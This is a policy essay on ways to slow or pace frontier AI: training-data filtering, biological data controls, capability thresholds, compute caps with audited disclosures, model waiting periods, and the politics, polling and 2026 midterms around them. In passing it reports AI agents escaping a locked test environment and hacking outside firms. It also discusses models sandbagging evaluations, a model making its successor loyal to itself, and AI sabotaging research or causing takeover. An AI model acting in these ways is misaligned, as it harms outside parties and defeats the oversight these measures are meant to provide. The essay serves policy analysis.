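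Scher and colleagues reply that a race would concentrate power even more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control it. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and joint control by several countries. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that more transparency would reduce the concentration of power during a slowdown, presumably because outsiders could see whether someone was preparing to seize control.

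Their reply is convincing if the race would otherwise end in superintelligence soon. If not, it is weaker, because governments would have taken on new powers to prevent something that was not about to happen. Carlsmith suggests dividing authority between several bodies and setting an end date for their powers, but a rival could wait for that date, just as it could wait out a company's pause.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects some critics' charge that Plan A's chip tracking is a "global panopticon". The charge is exaggerated at present, because a rule for clusters worth $500,000 would not affect home computers. But if the computing needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. Governments would then have to watch far more people or accept less certainty.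 The MIRI draft tries to avoid this by restricting research, which would mean watching researchers instead.

### Ground given up to authoritarian states

Many Americans who accept the danger of AI still fear a world in which China leads. An agreement could end democracies' lead by giving China time to catch up or access to American methods. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among their proposal's drawbacks. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter praised its criticism that Plan A would empower China, and asked how a deal could preserve the present balance of power.

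Carlsmith takes this worry seriously, and objects to people in AI safety who treat permanent authoritarian rule as unimportant beside extinction. His risk figures can be used to work out how large the loss would have to be before racing was better. If the United States has two chances in three of winning a race, and *v* is 0.5, racing is worth 0.4. A deal that kept the risk at 10 per cent would be worth 0.45, even if China led the world afterwards.

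The answer changes for someone who thinks Chinese leadership would be as bad as extinction. For this person, racing is worth 0.33, so a deal is better only if it leaves the United States at least a 37 per cent chance of leading. An agreement that froze both countries in their present positions would probably meet this condition, but one that required the United States to share everything it knows might not.

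China has the opposite concern, because a freeze would make its disadvantage permanent. American negotiators would probably have to offer something in return, such as more chips for approved uses or a say in when development resumes. Each concession would make China more likely to keep the agreement but leave the United States with a smaller lead if it failed.

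## Restricting one dangerous capability or slowing AI as a whole

A government or company that decides to delay a hazard, alone or by agreement, must choose what to limit. A targeted restriction limits only one hazardous capability, such as help with making viruses. A general slowdown delays progress on all frontier models, usually by limiting the computing power used to improve them. Either kind may also slow work on defences, which would cancel out some of the time gained.

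### Taking dangerous knowledge out of a model

Language models learn most of what they know from text, so developers can try removing dangerous text before training. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. They used a list of suspicious terms to find documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, and an AI classifier to decide which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

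The filtered models knew much less about biological threats than unfiltered ones but did as well on other subjects. To imitate attackers, O'Brien's team then trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this text as models whose developers had added safeguards only after training. Filtering is most useful for models that anyone can download and modify, because no company can monitor how people use them.

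However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody gave them, for example through a search tool. A model that browses the web may therefore recover some of what the filter removed.

Later tests also had encouraging results. In August 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that filtering training data had removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge, without noticeable damage to its other abilities. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering worked better on larger models, and in the largest it reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have. Even that model was far smaller than frontier models, which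 may be able to work out missing facts from general biology.

One company's filter does not restrict a rival's unfiltered model. But a developer that filters loses few customers and almost no speed, so it has much less reason to break an agreement than a developer that has stopped training. Nobody can recall the unfiltered models people have already downloaded, so filtering can delay only the capabilities those models lack.

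### Controls on biological data and design tools

Biological design tools are AI models trained on genetic sequences or protein structures instead of text. Scientists can use them to design medicines, but attackers might use them to make a virus more dangerous. When the Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a DNA model released for anyone to download in 2025, it left out the genetic sequences of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

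James Black and colleagues tested this safeguard by training Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It also gained a slight ability to identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The experiment suggests that filtering protects a downloadable model poorly if an attacker can obtain the missing data, and many viral genomes are in public databases.

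Some scientists therefore want to control the data itself. A group including Jassi Pannu proposed in *Science* in 2026 keeping most biological data open and placing the strictest controls on new data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Databases and research funders could check who gets access. The controls would delay an attacker until somebody leaked the data or a laboratory elsewhere produced similar results. Vaccine researchers would lose some time applying for access.

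Governments can also regulate biological AI tools, but rules written for frontier AI may not cover them. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The research group Epoch AI found that only 3 per cent of 375 biological models had any safeguards. University laboratories build many of these tools, so a regulator would have to oversee far more developers than the few companies building frontier AI.

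### Why one capability is hard to separate from the rest

Filtering training data works best on knowledge that appears in few documents and that few users need. Most hazardous capabilities don't rely on knowledge of this kind. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it, and a model learns that skill from ordinary code. A developer that removed enough code to prevent hacking would also remove the model's ability to program. Even in biology, hazardous knowledge is partly tied to general ability. In Ren and colleagues' tests, more capable models tended to know more that could help someone make biological weapons.

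A company can instead leave the skill in the model and block dangerous requests. Suppose that one in 100,000 biology conversations is malicious, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of malicious conversations but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of innocent ones. It would block about 1,000 innocent conversations for every malicious one. Attackers can also split a project into questions that each look harmless.

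Loss of control is even harder to target. The capability that most worries supporters of pacing is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. It requires programming, mathematics and good judgement about experiments, all of which developers want models to have for other reasons. Developers can't prevent it by removing a small set of documents from the training data. A regulator can only limit how companies use their models, or how much computing power they put into improving them.

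### Thresholds that hold a model back

A capability threshold makes a model's development depend on its safeguards. Evaluators test whether the model can do something dangerous, such as guide an amateur through making a virus. If it can, the developer is barred from releasing it, or from training it further, until the necessary protections are ready. This applies the ordering argument directly, because the delay lasts as long as the defence takes.

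Blocking a release prevents outsiders from misusing a model, but the model can still be stolen or escape its developer's control. A threshold meant to prevent theft or loss of control therefore has to cover training and internal use too. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei says the government should be able to block both commercial releases and internal training or deployment.

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that frontier developers test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the authority to act. According to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (The Decoder), the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to report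 serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months.

Competition can lead companies to abandon voluntary thresholds. In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train models too dangerous for its safeguards to handle. It dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that one company stopping would not help if its rivals carried on.

Legal thresholds would still depend on good measurements. A company could train a model to do badly on a test. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by training the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps, and by using AI to search the company's research records for signs of cheating. But evidence can be ambiguous even when nobody cheats. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually good access and could publish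 their main conclusions about risk, but they reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Outsiders would have trouble judging a disputed threshold decision from the evidence that was published.

A threshold delays a model only until its safeguards are ready, so there is no delay if they are ready when the model is. If nobody knows how to make the model safe, the delay could last for years, and hospitals and security teams would also go without the model unless they got special access.

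### Capping capabilities research

A compute cap limits the share of its computing power that a company may use to make future models more capable. The table shows Larsen and Dean's example of a company that shifts most of the computing power it used for this purpose to other work.

| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
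| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities figures include customer conversations that the company later uses for training. Customers get more computing power under this plan, so a security team could run today's models more often or more cheaply, but it would wait longer for better ones. A defence that needs many copies of an existing model might therefore arrive sooner, while one that needs a more capable model would arrive later.

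Larsen and Dean think a stricter cap of 15 per cent would gain about a year, which is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

A rough calculation shows why the gain is limited. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses a scenario in which a company's computing power doubles every six months. By the square-root rule, cutting the capabilities share from 66 to 15 per cent would slow research to about 48 per cent of its normal speed. But the company keeps adding chips. Once its total has grown 4.4-fold, 15 per cent of the new total is as much as 66 per cent of the old one. In general, if the share falls from *a* to *b* and computing power doubles every *t* months, the cap can delay a milestone by at most

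*t* × log₂(*a*/*b*) months.

Here the delay is at most about 13 months, however distant the milestone. A milestone that would otherwise be 18 months away would arrive about nine months late. A percentage cap therefore provides only one limited delay. To gain more time, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total number of chips.

Lifland and colleagues propose minimum shares for customers and published safety research that have a similar effect, since they leave only 5 per cent for capabilities. By the formula above, cutting capabilities from 66 to 5 per cent would allow a delay of up to 22 months. But they assume that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 per cent for capabilities would, which reduces the maximum to about 16 months. They would start the published-safety share at about 5 per cent and raise it only once the research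 seemed to be advancing safety without advancing capabilities much.

The simplest version of a slowdown is to require AI companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which amounts to a pause in improving models. Lifland and colleagues believe the American government could enforce this with almost no preparation, and suggest it as a stopgap while officials set up something better. Auditors would have to check that the customers were genuine, because a company might otherwise sell access to a friendly firm that did AI research on its behalf.

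### Who should give up the computing power

A company could also move computing power from serving customers to safety research, which would not delay new models. In Gan's scenario, a company starts with 50 per cent of its computing power in capabilities research, 5 per cent in safety and 45 per cent serving customers. If it diverts about two months' worth of customers' supply to safety research, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

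Taking the computing power from capabilities research has the same mixed effect on risk that a pause has in Gan's earlier model. It also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that developers would free up once they finished the research.

The result reverses if capabilities research uses more than 64 per cent of computing power. Taking a little from research then causes less delay, and customers have less to spare. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capabilities research should give up at least some of the computing power. The comparison between research and customers as sources of computing power is more useful than the estimated probabilities of catastrophe, which again rest on forecasters' judgements.

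### Checking how a company uses its chips

A cap is useful only if outsiders can check it. Computing power has some advantages here. The United Nations report on verification notes that people can measure it, and that only a few companies have enough of it to build frontier models. However, counting a company's chips doesn't reveal what the company uses them for. To address this, Larsen and Dean propose a "verified compute allocation disclosure".

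1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the time used and other details that depend on the job. For research, these include the code and data. For a model answering questions, they include the model's name, whether the answers will feed into training and, unless the customer has a no-retention agreement, the conversation.
2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. It uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and estimates how many chips were idle.
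3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it has classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to appear.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

The random sample would make large-scale cheating risky. If 5 per cent of the computing power in the non-capabilities category went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have a 79 per cent chance of including at least one misclassified project. Over two reports, the chance would rise to 95 per cent. Readers would still have to recognise the project as capabilities work from the company's description.

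Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also count work as capabilities when its classification is in doubt, but suggest ignoring activities that use very little computing power. This exemption keeps the rule simple, but a small experiment can sometimes lead to a valuable idea.

Larsen and Dean admit this basic system could not withstand companies determined to cheat. They worry most about misclassified work and computing power outside the company's own records, such as chips rented through somebody else. They think stronger auditing could bring the error as low as about 6 per cent. If they mean 6 per cent of all computing power, a company that reported 15 per cent for capabilities could be using 21 per cent, and the maximum delay would fall from about 13 months to ten.

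Companies have begun to disclose some of this voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Governments could build on these disclosures before they decide whether to impose a cap. Other restrictions need similar records, because without them a company could follow a safety rule on the chips it declares and ignore it on the rest.

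### Making new models wait

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period: for the first 60 to 90 days, nobody should use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day trial is a shorter version of this rule. Customers may still use the model, so the restriction is targeted, but it slows frontier AI as a whole by slowing the research behind every later model.

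annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how such a law might work in practice. During training, a company regularly saves a copy of the model. It sends an auditor a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. The company may then use that copy only for safety testing until the wait is over. The wait could begin at ten days and rise to 90 as models develop problems that take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could allow one copy to be used early, for example to stop a harmful model that was already causing damage.

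Training continues during the wait. annawang argues that blocking it would give companies a reason to submit fewer copies for testing and would create an overhang of unused algorithms.

A company might try to escape the rule by improving its model in steps too small to count. The proposal prevents this by comparing each copy with the last model that completed its wait. If the law covered improvements of 10 per cent or more and a company made 3 per cent steps, the fourth step would trigger a new wait.

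Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, or about two days for every day of waiting. The wait is most useful when AI does most of the research, because keeping a new model out of the laboratory then slows the work most.

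Lifland and colleagues suggest a longer wait, with companies allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress less than minimum computing shares at first, but more once AI became very capable. It would also delay when a model could sabotage AI research or pass its goals on to its successor. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself quickly have less reason to object, because they would expect the rule to change very little.

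Waiting periods could leave defenders almost unaffected if the rules let them use the new model immediately. Amodei's proposed wait applies only to work on capabilities, while annawang's stops all internal use except safety testing, so a company's alignment researchers could not use the new model as an assistant. Broader exemptions help defenders, but auditors then have to decide what each task is for. Rivals could also use a newly released model in their own research, so the rule would have to cover them as well as the model's developer.

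### When better algorithms need fewer chips

The algorithmic progress that would erode the MIRI draft's limits already affects other rules based on computing power. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, some of these models advanced the frontier, and McCandlish credits algorithms for much of the recent progress. He also said that, because of the 10²⁶ threshold, the rules had not covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

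Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about two years of algorithmic progress at the rate Scher and colleagues cite. Anthropic also proposes reviewing the criteria every year and eventually basing them on capabilities, The Decoder reports.

The figures are more worrying for international agreements. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that Plan A relies on inspectors monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit new algorithms. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about 3,200 chips could perform 10²⁶ in a year. At 2025 prices, those chips would cost around $100 million, which many companies and most governments could afford. A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the most capable may have used more.

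A secret project with enough chips for one training run would still have to discover or steal the methods that made the run so efficient. Some methods also help much less at a small scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the alternative in a training run of 10²⁰ operations, but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Publishing such a method would help someone with a few chips much less than it would help a large company. Davidson thinks this dependence on scale is unlikely to slow a leading company's own progress much, so it gives more reason to doubt the danger from small secret projects than the danger from fast progress at the frontier.

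Algorithmic progress weakens a cap on all capabilities research less than it weakens a threshold for a single training run, because researchers use computing power to test new algorithms and a cap therefore slows the discovery of better ones. McCandlish says that computing power remains important to AI research, and that regulators should look at capabilities and the speed of research as well as the size of training runs. A cap would fail only if AI systems became so good at choosing experiments that they needed very few.

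Another option is to limit a model's measured performance. Pachocki's perplexity proposal would set common limits on pretraining loss, which is another form of perplexity. Companies would promise not to go below each limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Loss falls with better algorithms as well as more chips, so it would reflect progress that a count of operations misses. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its finished model much more capable.

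### Safety thresholds or compute caps

Amodei wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. The AI Futures Project would rather cap capabilities research now. They disagree largely about whether anyone can yet judge how dangerous a model is.

Thresholds have advantages if the judgements are good. Lifland and colleagues concede that most of the delay from a constant cap comes while models are still fairly weak, although a slowdown would be more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research. A cap also gives a company no reason to choose a safer design. If a model tried to make its successor loyal to itself, the company should withdraw it rather than merely slow down. Under a limit on risk, companies could benefit from using safer but less efficient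 methods, and could go faster once they had good evidence of safety.

In August, the group thought a limit on risk would be the ideal system but would need more preparation. It has since argued that this is not the right way to pace AI for now. The risk is very hard to measure. American aviation rules allow at most one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The AI Futures Project's example for AI allows about one chance in 100 per month of losing control permanently, and even that might be very difficult to achieve. An assessor would have to distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent risk of an event that has never happened, while the company insisted that its model was safe. A government could also use the assessment to punish a company it disliked. A cap, by contrast, applies the same percentage to everyone, so favouritism is easier to detect.

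The AI Futures Project currently has the better argument on loss of control, because even a flawed cap slows research, whereas a flawed risk assessment may let a dangerous model through without any delay. Thresholds are easier to defend when evaluators can test for a specific danger and know which safeguard would reduce it, such as when a model could help someone make a known type of pathogen.

A government can also combine the two approaches. IFP proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power to other uses, such as serving customers and developing new applications. Evaluators would only have to decide when the slowdown should start, and auditors could check whether the computing power had moved. This avoids the drawbacks of an early cap, but the slowdown may start too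 late if evaluators fail to notice that a company has crossed a threshold.

The table compares the main designs. The delays for caps and waiting periods are model estimates, and nobody has comparable figures for the targeted restrictions.

| Design | What it limits | Who checks | Main leaks | Benefits lost | Time gained | Effect on defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Knowledge of biological threats | Auditors who can see the data | Unfiltered models, web search | Few outside specialised biology | Until an unfiltered model is as capable | Small if vetted scientists can use a full model |
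| Controls on biological data and tools | Access to sensitive data and the tools trained on it | Databases, funders, regulators | Copied data, research abroad | Some scientists wait for access | Until attackers get the data or tools | Some delay to vaccine research |
| Capability thresholds | Training or release without matching safeguards | Evaluators and a government agency | Missed capabilities, pressure on assessors | Everything the blocked model could do | As long as the safeguards are late | Delay unless defenders get special access |
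| 15 per cent cap on capabilities | Computing power for capabilities research | Auditors of computing records | Misclassified jobs, outside chips | Better models arrive later | About a year | More use of today's models, longer wait for better ones |
| Minimum shares of 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety work | Computing power left for capabilities | Auditors, and readers of the published work | Spillover, false customers | Better models arrive later | At most about 16 months | More use of today's models, longer wait for better ones |
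| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Use of new models in capabilities research | Auditors of model use | Older models, mislabelled research | Few if customers get the model at once | About 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5–5 to nearly all white-collar work | Small if the rule exempts safety and security work |

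## Which lever governments and voters will accept

Most restrictions on AI are at a political disadvantage because they impose large costs on a few companies and spread the benefits thinly over everyone else. Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such measures often fail even when they would do more good than harm. Suppose a rule would cost five AI companies $10 billion each and be worth $200 to each of 300 million people. The total benefit of $60 billion would exceed the total cost of $50 billion. But each company has good reason to spend many millions fighting the rule, while each citizen has only $200 at stake and can leave the campaigning to others.

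Paying for defences reverses this pattern. Each taxpayer pays a few dollars, and the laboratories, vaccine makers and security companies that receive the money have a reason to lobby for more. This supports Sandberg's claim that it is easier to win support for speeding up protective technology than for slowing down risky technology.

But he notes that companies often want restrictions on their rivals. Besides the dairy farmers who fought margarine, he mentions the American music and film industries, which supported bills against phonographs and video recorders. Those bills failed, or led only to a tax on recording media that went to the industry. The music industry did stop consumers from making high-fidelity recordings on digital audio tape. A restriction is therefore easier to pass when an organised group expects to profit from it. Sandberg adds that when no strong group pushes for limits,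 a technology tends to develop until it is hard to stop.

Funding for defences also has political weaknesses. People can't know that a vaccine would save them in a future outbreak, so those who would benefit could not organise when the US health department wound down its mRNA projects in 2025. Funding can also become an excuse for avoiding restriction. In 1954, American tobacco companies set up a committee to pay for research on smoking and health, and for years they argued against regulation on the grounds that more research was needed. An AI company could use its safety grants in the same way.

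Sandberg also expects efforts to speed up defences to meet resistance when one group's gain is another's loss. Few people would oppose a grant for air filters. But if a government made AI companies reserve a tenth of their chips for defenders, paying customers would lose those chips and the companies would object.

### The money on each side

Spending on protection is tiny compared with spending on AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together invested about $400 billion in capital projects in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. In the same year Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of AI safety, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in one call for proposals. That call was only part of its giving, but the amount offered was one ten-thousandth of what the four companies invested.

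The industry's political spending is also small relative to its revenue. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their backers gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections, less than 0.5 per cent of the American AI market's 2025 revenue. Some of this money came from Anthropic and supports stricter rules. The table also includes figures from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) and Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

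| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Capital investment by four large technology companies | About $400 billion | 2025 |
| Revenue of the American AI market (Campaign Legal Center) | About $41 billion | 2025 |
| Budget sought by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations | About $700 million a year | 2022–2026 |
| Political gifts by AI companies and their backers (Campaign Legal Center) | Over $180 million | Before the 2026 midterms |
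| British government's first funding for what became its AI Security Institute | £100 million | Announced in 2023 |
| AI super PACs' spending on seats in Congress (Stan) | $79 million | 2026 election cycle |
| Campaign advertisements about AI and holding technology companies to account (Tech Oversight) | About $60 million | 2026 election cycle |
| Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research | About $40 million | 2025 |
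| Lobbying by Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI (Transformer) | $9.6 million | One quarter of 2025 |

The comparison leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety work, which may well exceed all the philanthropic funding. Transformer reports that Anthropic employees say they will give away billions, so philanthropy could also grow quickly.

Super PACs are groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The larger of the two AI networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

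The two networks spent between $21 million and $23 million on a single Democratic primary in New York, according to Stan and to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. They fought over Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, who lost. The winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money may have removed a candidate without changing the policy. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham for the Senate. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

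The networks' advertisements often made no argument about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement and another that praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". This suggests that the industry knew its cause was unpopular. But its failure at the polls is weak evidence of how well its lobbying works, because lobbying happens out of voters' sight and usually concerns the details of a bill.

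### What voters say about slowing AI

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), and most want more regulation (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *AI Topline*, 2026). Gallup asked people to choose between safety rules and speed. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, made the choice harder by mentioning the American lead. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* cover particular rules. Pollsters ask about funding for defences much less often, and the closest question is in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026).

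| Poll | Date | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Gallup | 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
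| Change Research (Swartz) | 3–7 April 2026 | Is stricter regulation better, even if China may take the lead? | A majority say yes |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 8% too much |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026 | Should the federal government be able to block an AI system found to pose a risk? | 80% yes |
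| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Mandatory standards or an outright ban? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Late 2025 | Do you support federal funding for AI research? | 46.5% support it |

These results count against a simple reading of Sandberg's claim, because restriction is popular with voters even when the question mentions a downside. They can't show whether defence funding is even more popular, because the Wisconsin question was about AI research in general, and people who distrust AI may have opposed the funding for that reason.

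Public support is strongest for measures between doing nothing and stopping AI development. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 78 per cent preferred mandatory standards and 8 per cent preferred no regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but the other pollsters got similar results.

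However, majority support in a poll does not easily become law. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites an August 2023 survey in which 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI down. More than three years later, Congress had not passed a law limiting how fast anyone may develop it. People can tell a pollster they support a slowdown without giving anything up, and few had been choosing candidates on this issue.

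Voters also disagree about who should be in charge. A December 2025 Fox News poll found that men and people over 65 preferred Congress to take control of AI development, while women and younger voters thought the industry should monitor itself. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 54 per cent of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly, but Trump opposes slowing it because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

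### What the companies have asked for

In July 2026 many staff and leaders of AI companies supported restriction, which suggests that it does not only harm those companies. The employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", had more than 1,200 signatures the day after it appeared (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki.

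A week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman felt this breach "viscerally" and that OpenAI paused its training. He said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. A statement with so many signatures probably takes longer than a week to organise, so the incident may have increased support for it without prompting it.

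The request was modest. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause, and that they disagree among themselves. Such a request is easy to sign because nobody loses money until the tools are used.

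OpenAI's official position is similar. The company says it believes the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hopes to contribute to work led by the American government, according to a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on his blog, thezvi. The statement doesn't commit OpenAI to doing anything now. OpenAI's president also donates to Leading the Future, which helps candidates who favour light regulation, although he gives that money as an individual. Supporting a particular bill that limits its own research would be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions.

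Anthropic has moved further. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that his company had campaigned for transparency laws because nothing stronger seemed politically possible and nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. He now wanted compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He wrote that tougher measures might become necessary, but he did not want to get ahead of the evidence. By November, he was calling for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

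So one of the companies that would bear the cost went from asking for disclosure to asking for a speed limit in about half a year. Sandberg's claim would not have predicted this, but the change fits a narrower version of it, in which companies resist being restrained alone but may welcome restraint that also applies to their rivals.

Politicians and AI companies have each been waiting for the other to act. In a letter published in September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate on pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). Five weeks earlier, the companies' employees had asked the government to make such coordination possible.

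### What the midterms decided

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and their supporters quickly called it a mandate to regulate AI. Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed guardrails. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a similar view from the journalist Casey Newton, though he also attributes the result to high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption.

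Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, disagrees about the cause. He thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep attacking the industry, counted 136 races with advertisements on technology companies' accountability, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. But the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption, which supports Hashim's reading, and people who voted against high electricity bills were not necessarily voting for a compute cap.

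The new Congress can still act on AI, regardless of why people voted as they did. Hashim expects it to pass a law in the first few months of 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thought Democrats might hold 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, so they would need only four Republican votes.

Trump could veto the bill, and an override requires two-thirds of each house. On Hashim's highest estimate of Democratic gains, an override would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican members of the House. Hashim thinks the defeat makes Trump more likely to sign, but this is a guess, because Trump is unpredictable. Investors don't seem to expect a drastic slowdown. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that analysts expect capital spending on AI to remain strong in 2027.

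### Local opposition to data centres

The clearest votes for restriction were local. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 ballot measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters supported restrictions or bans in all but one. Some Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and others banned all data centres.

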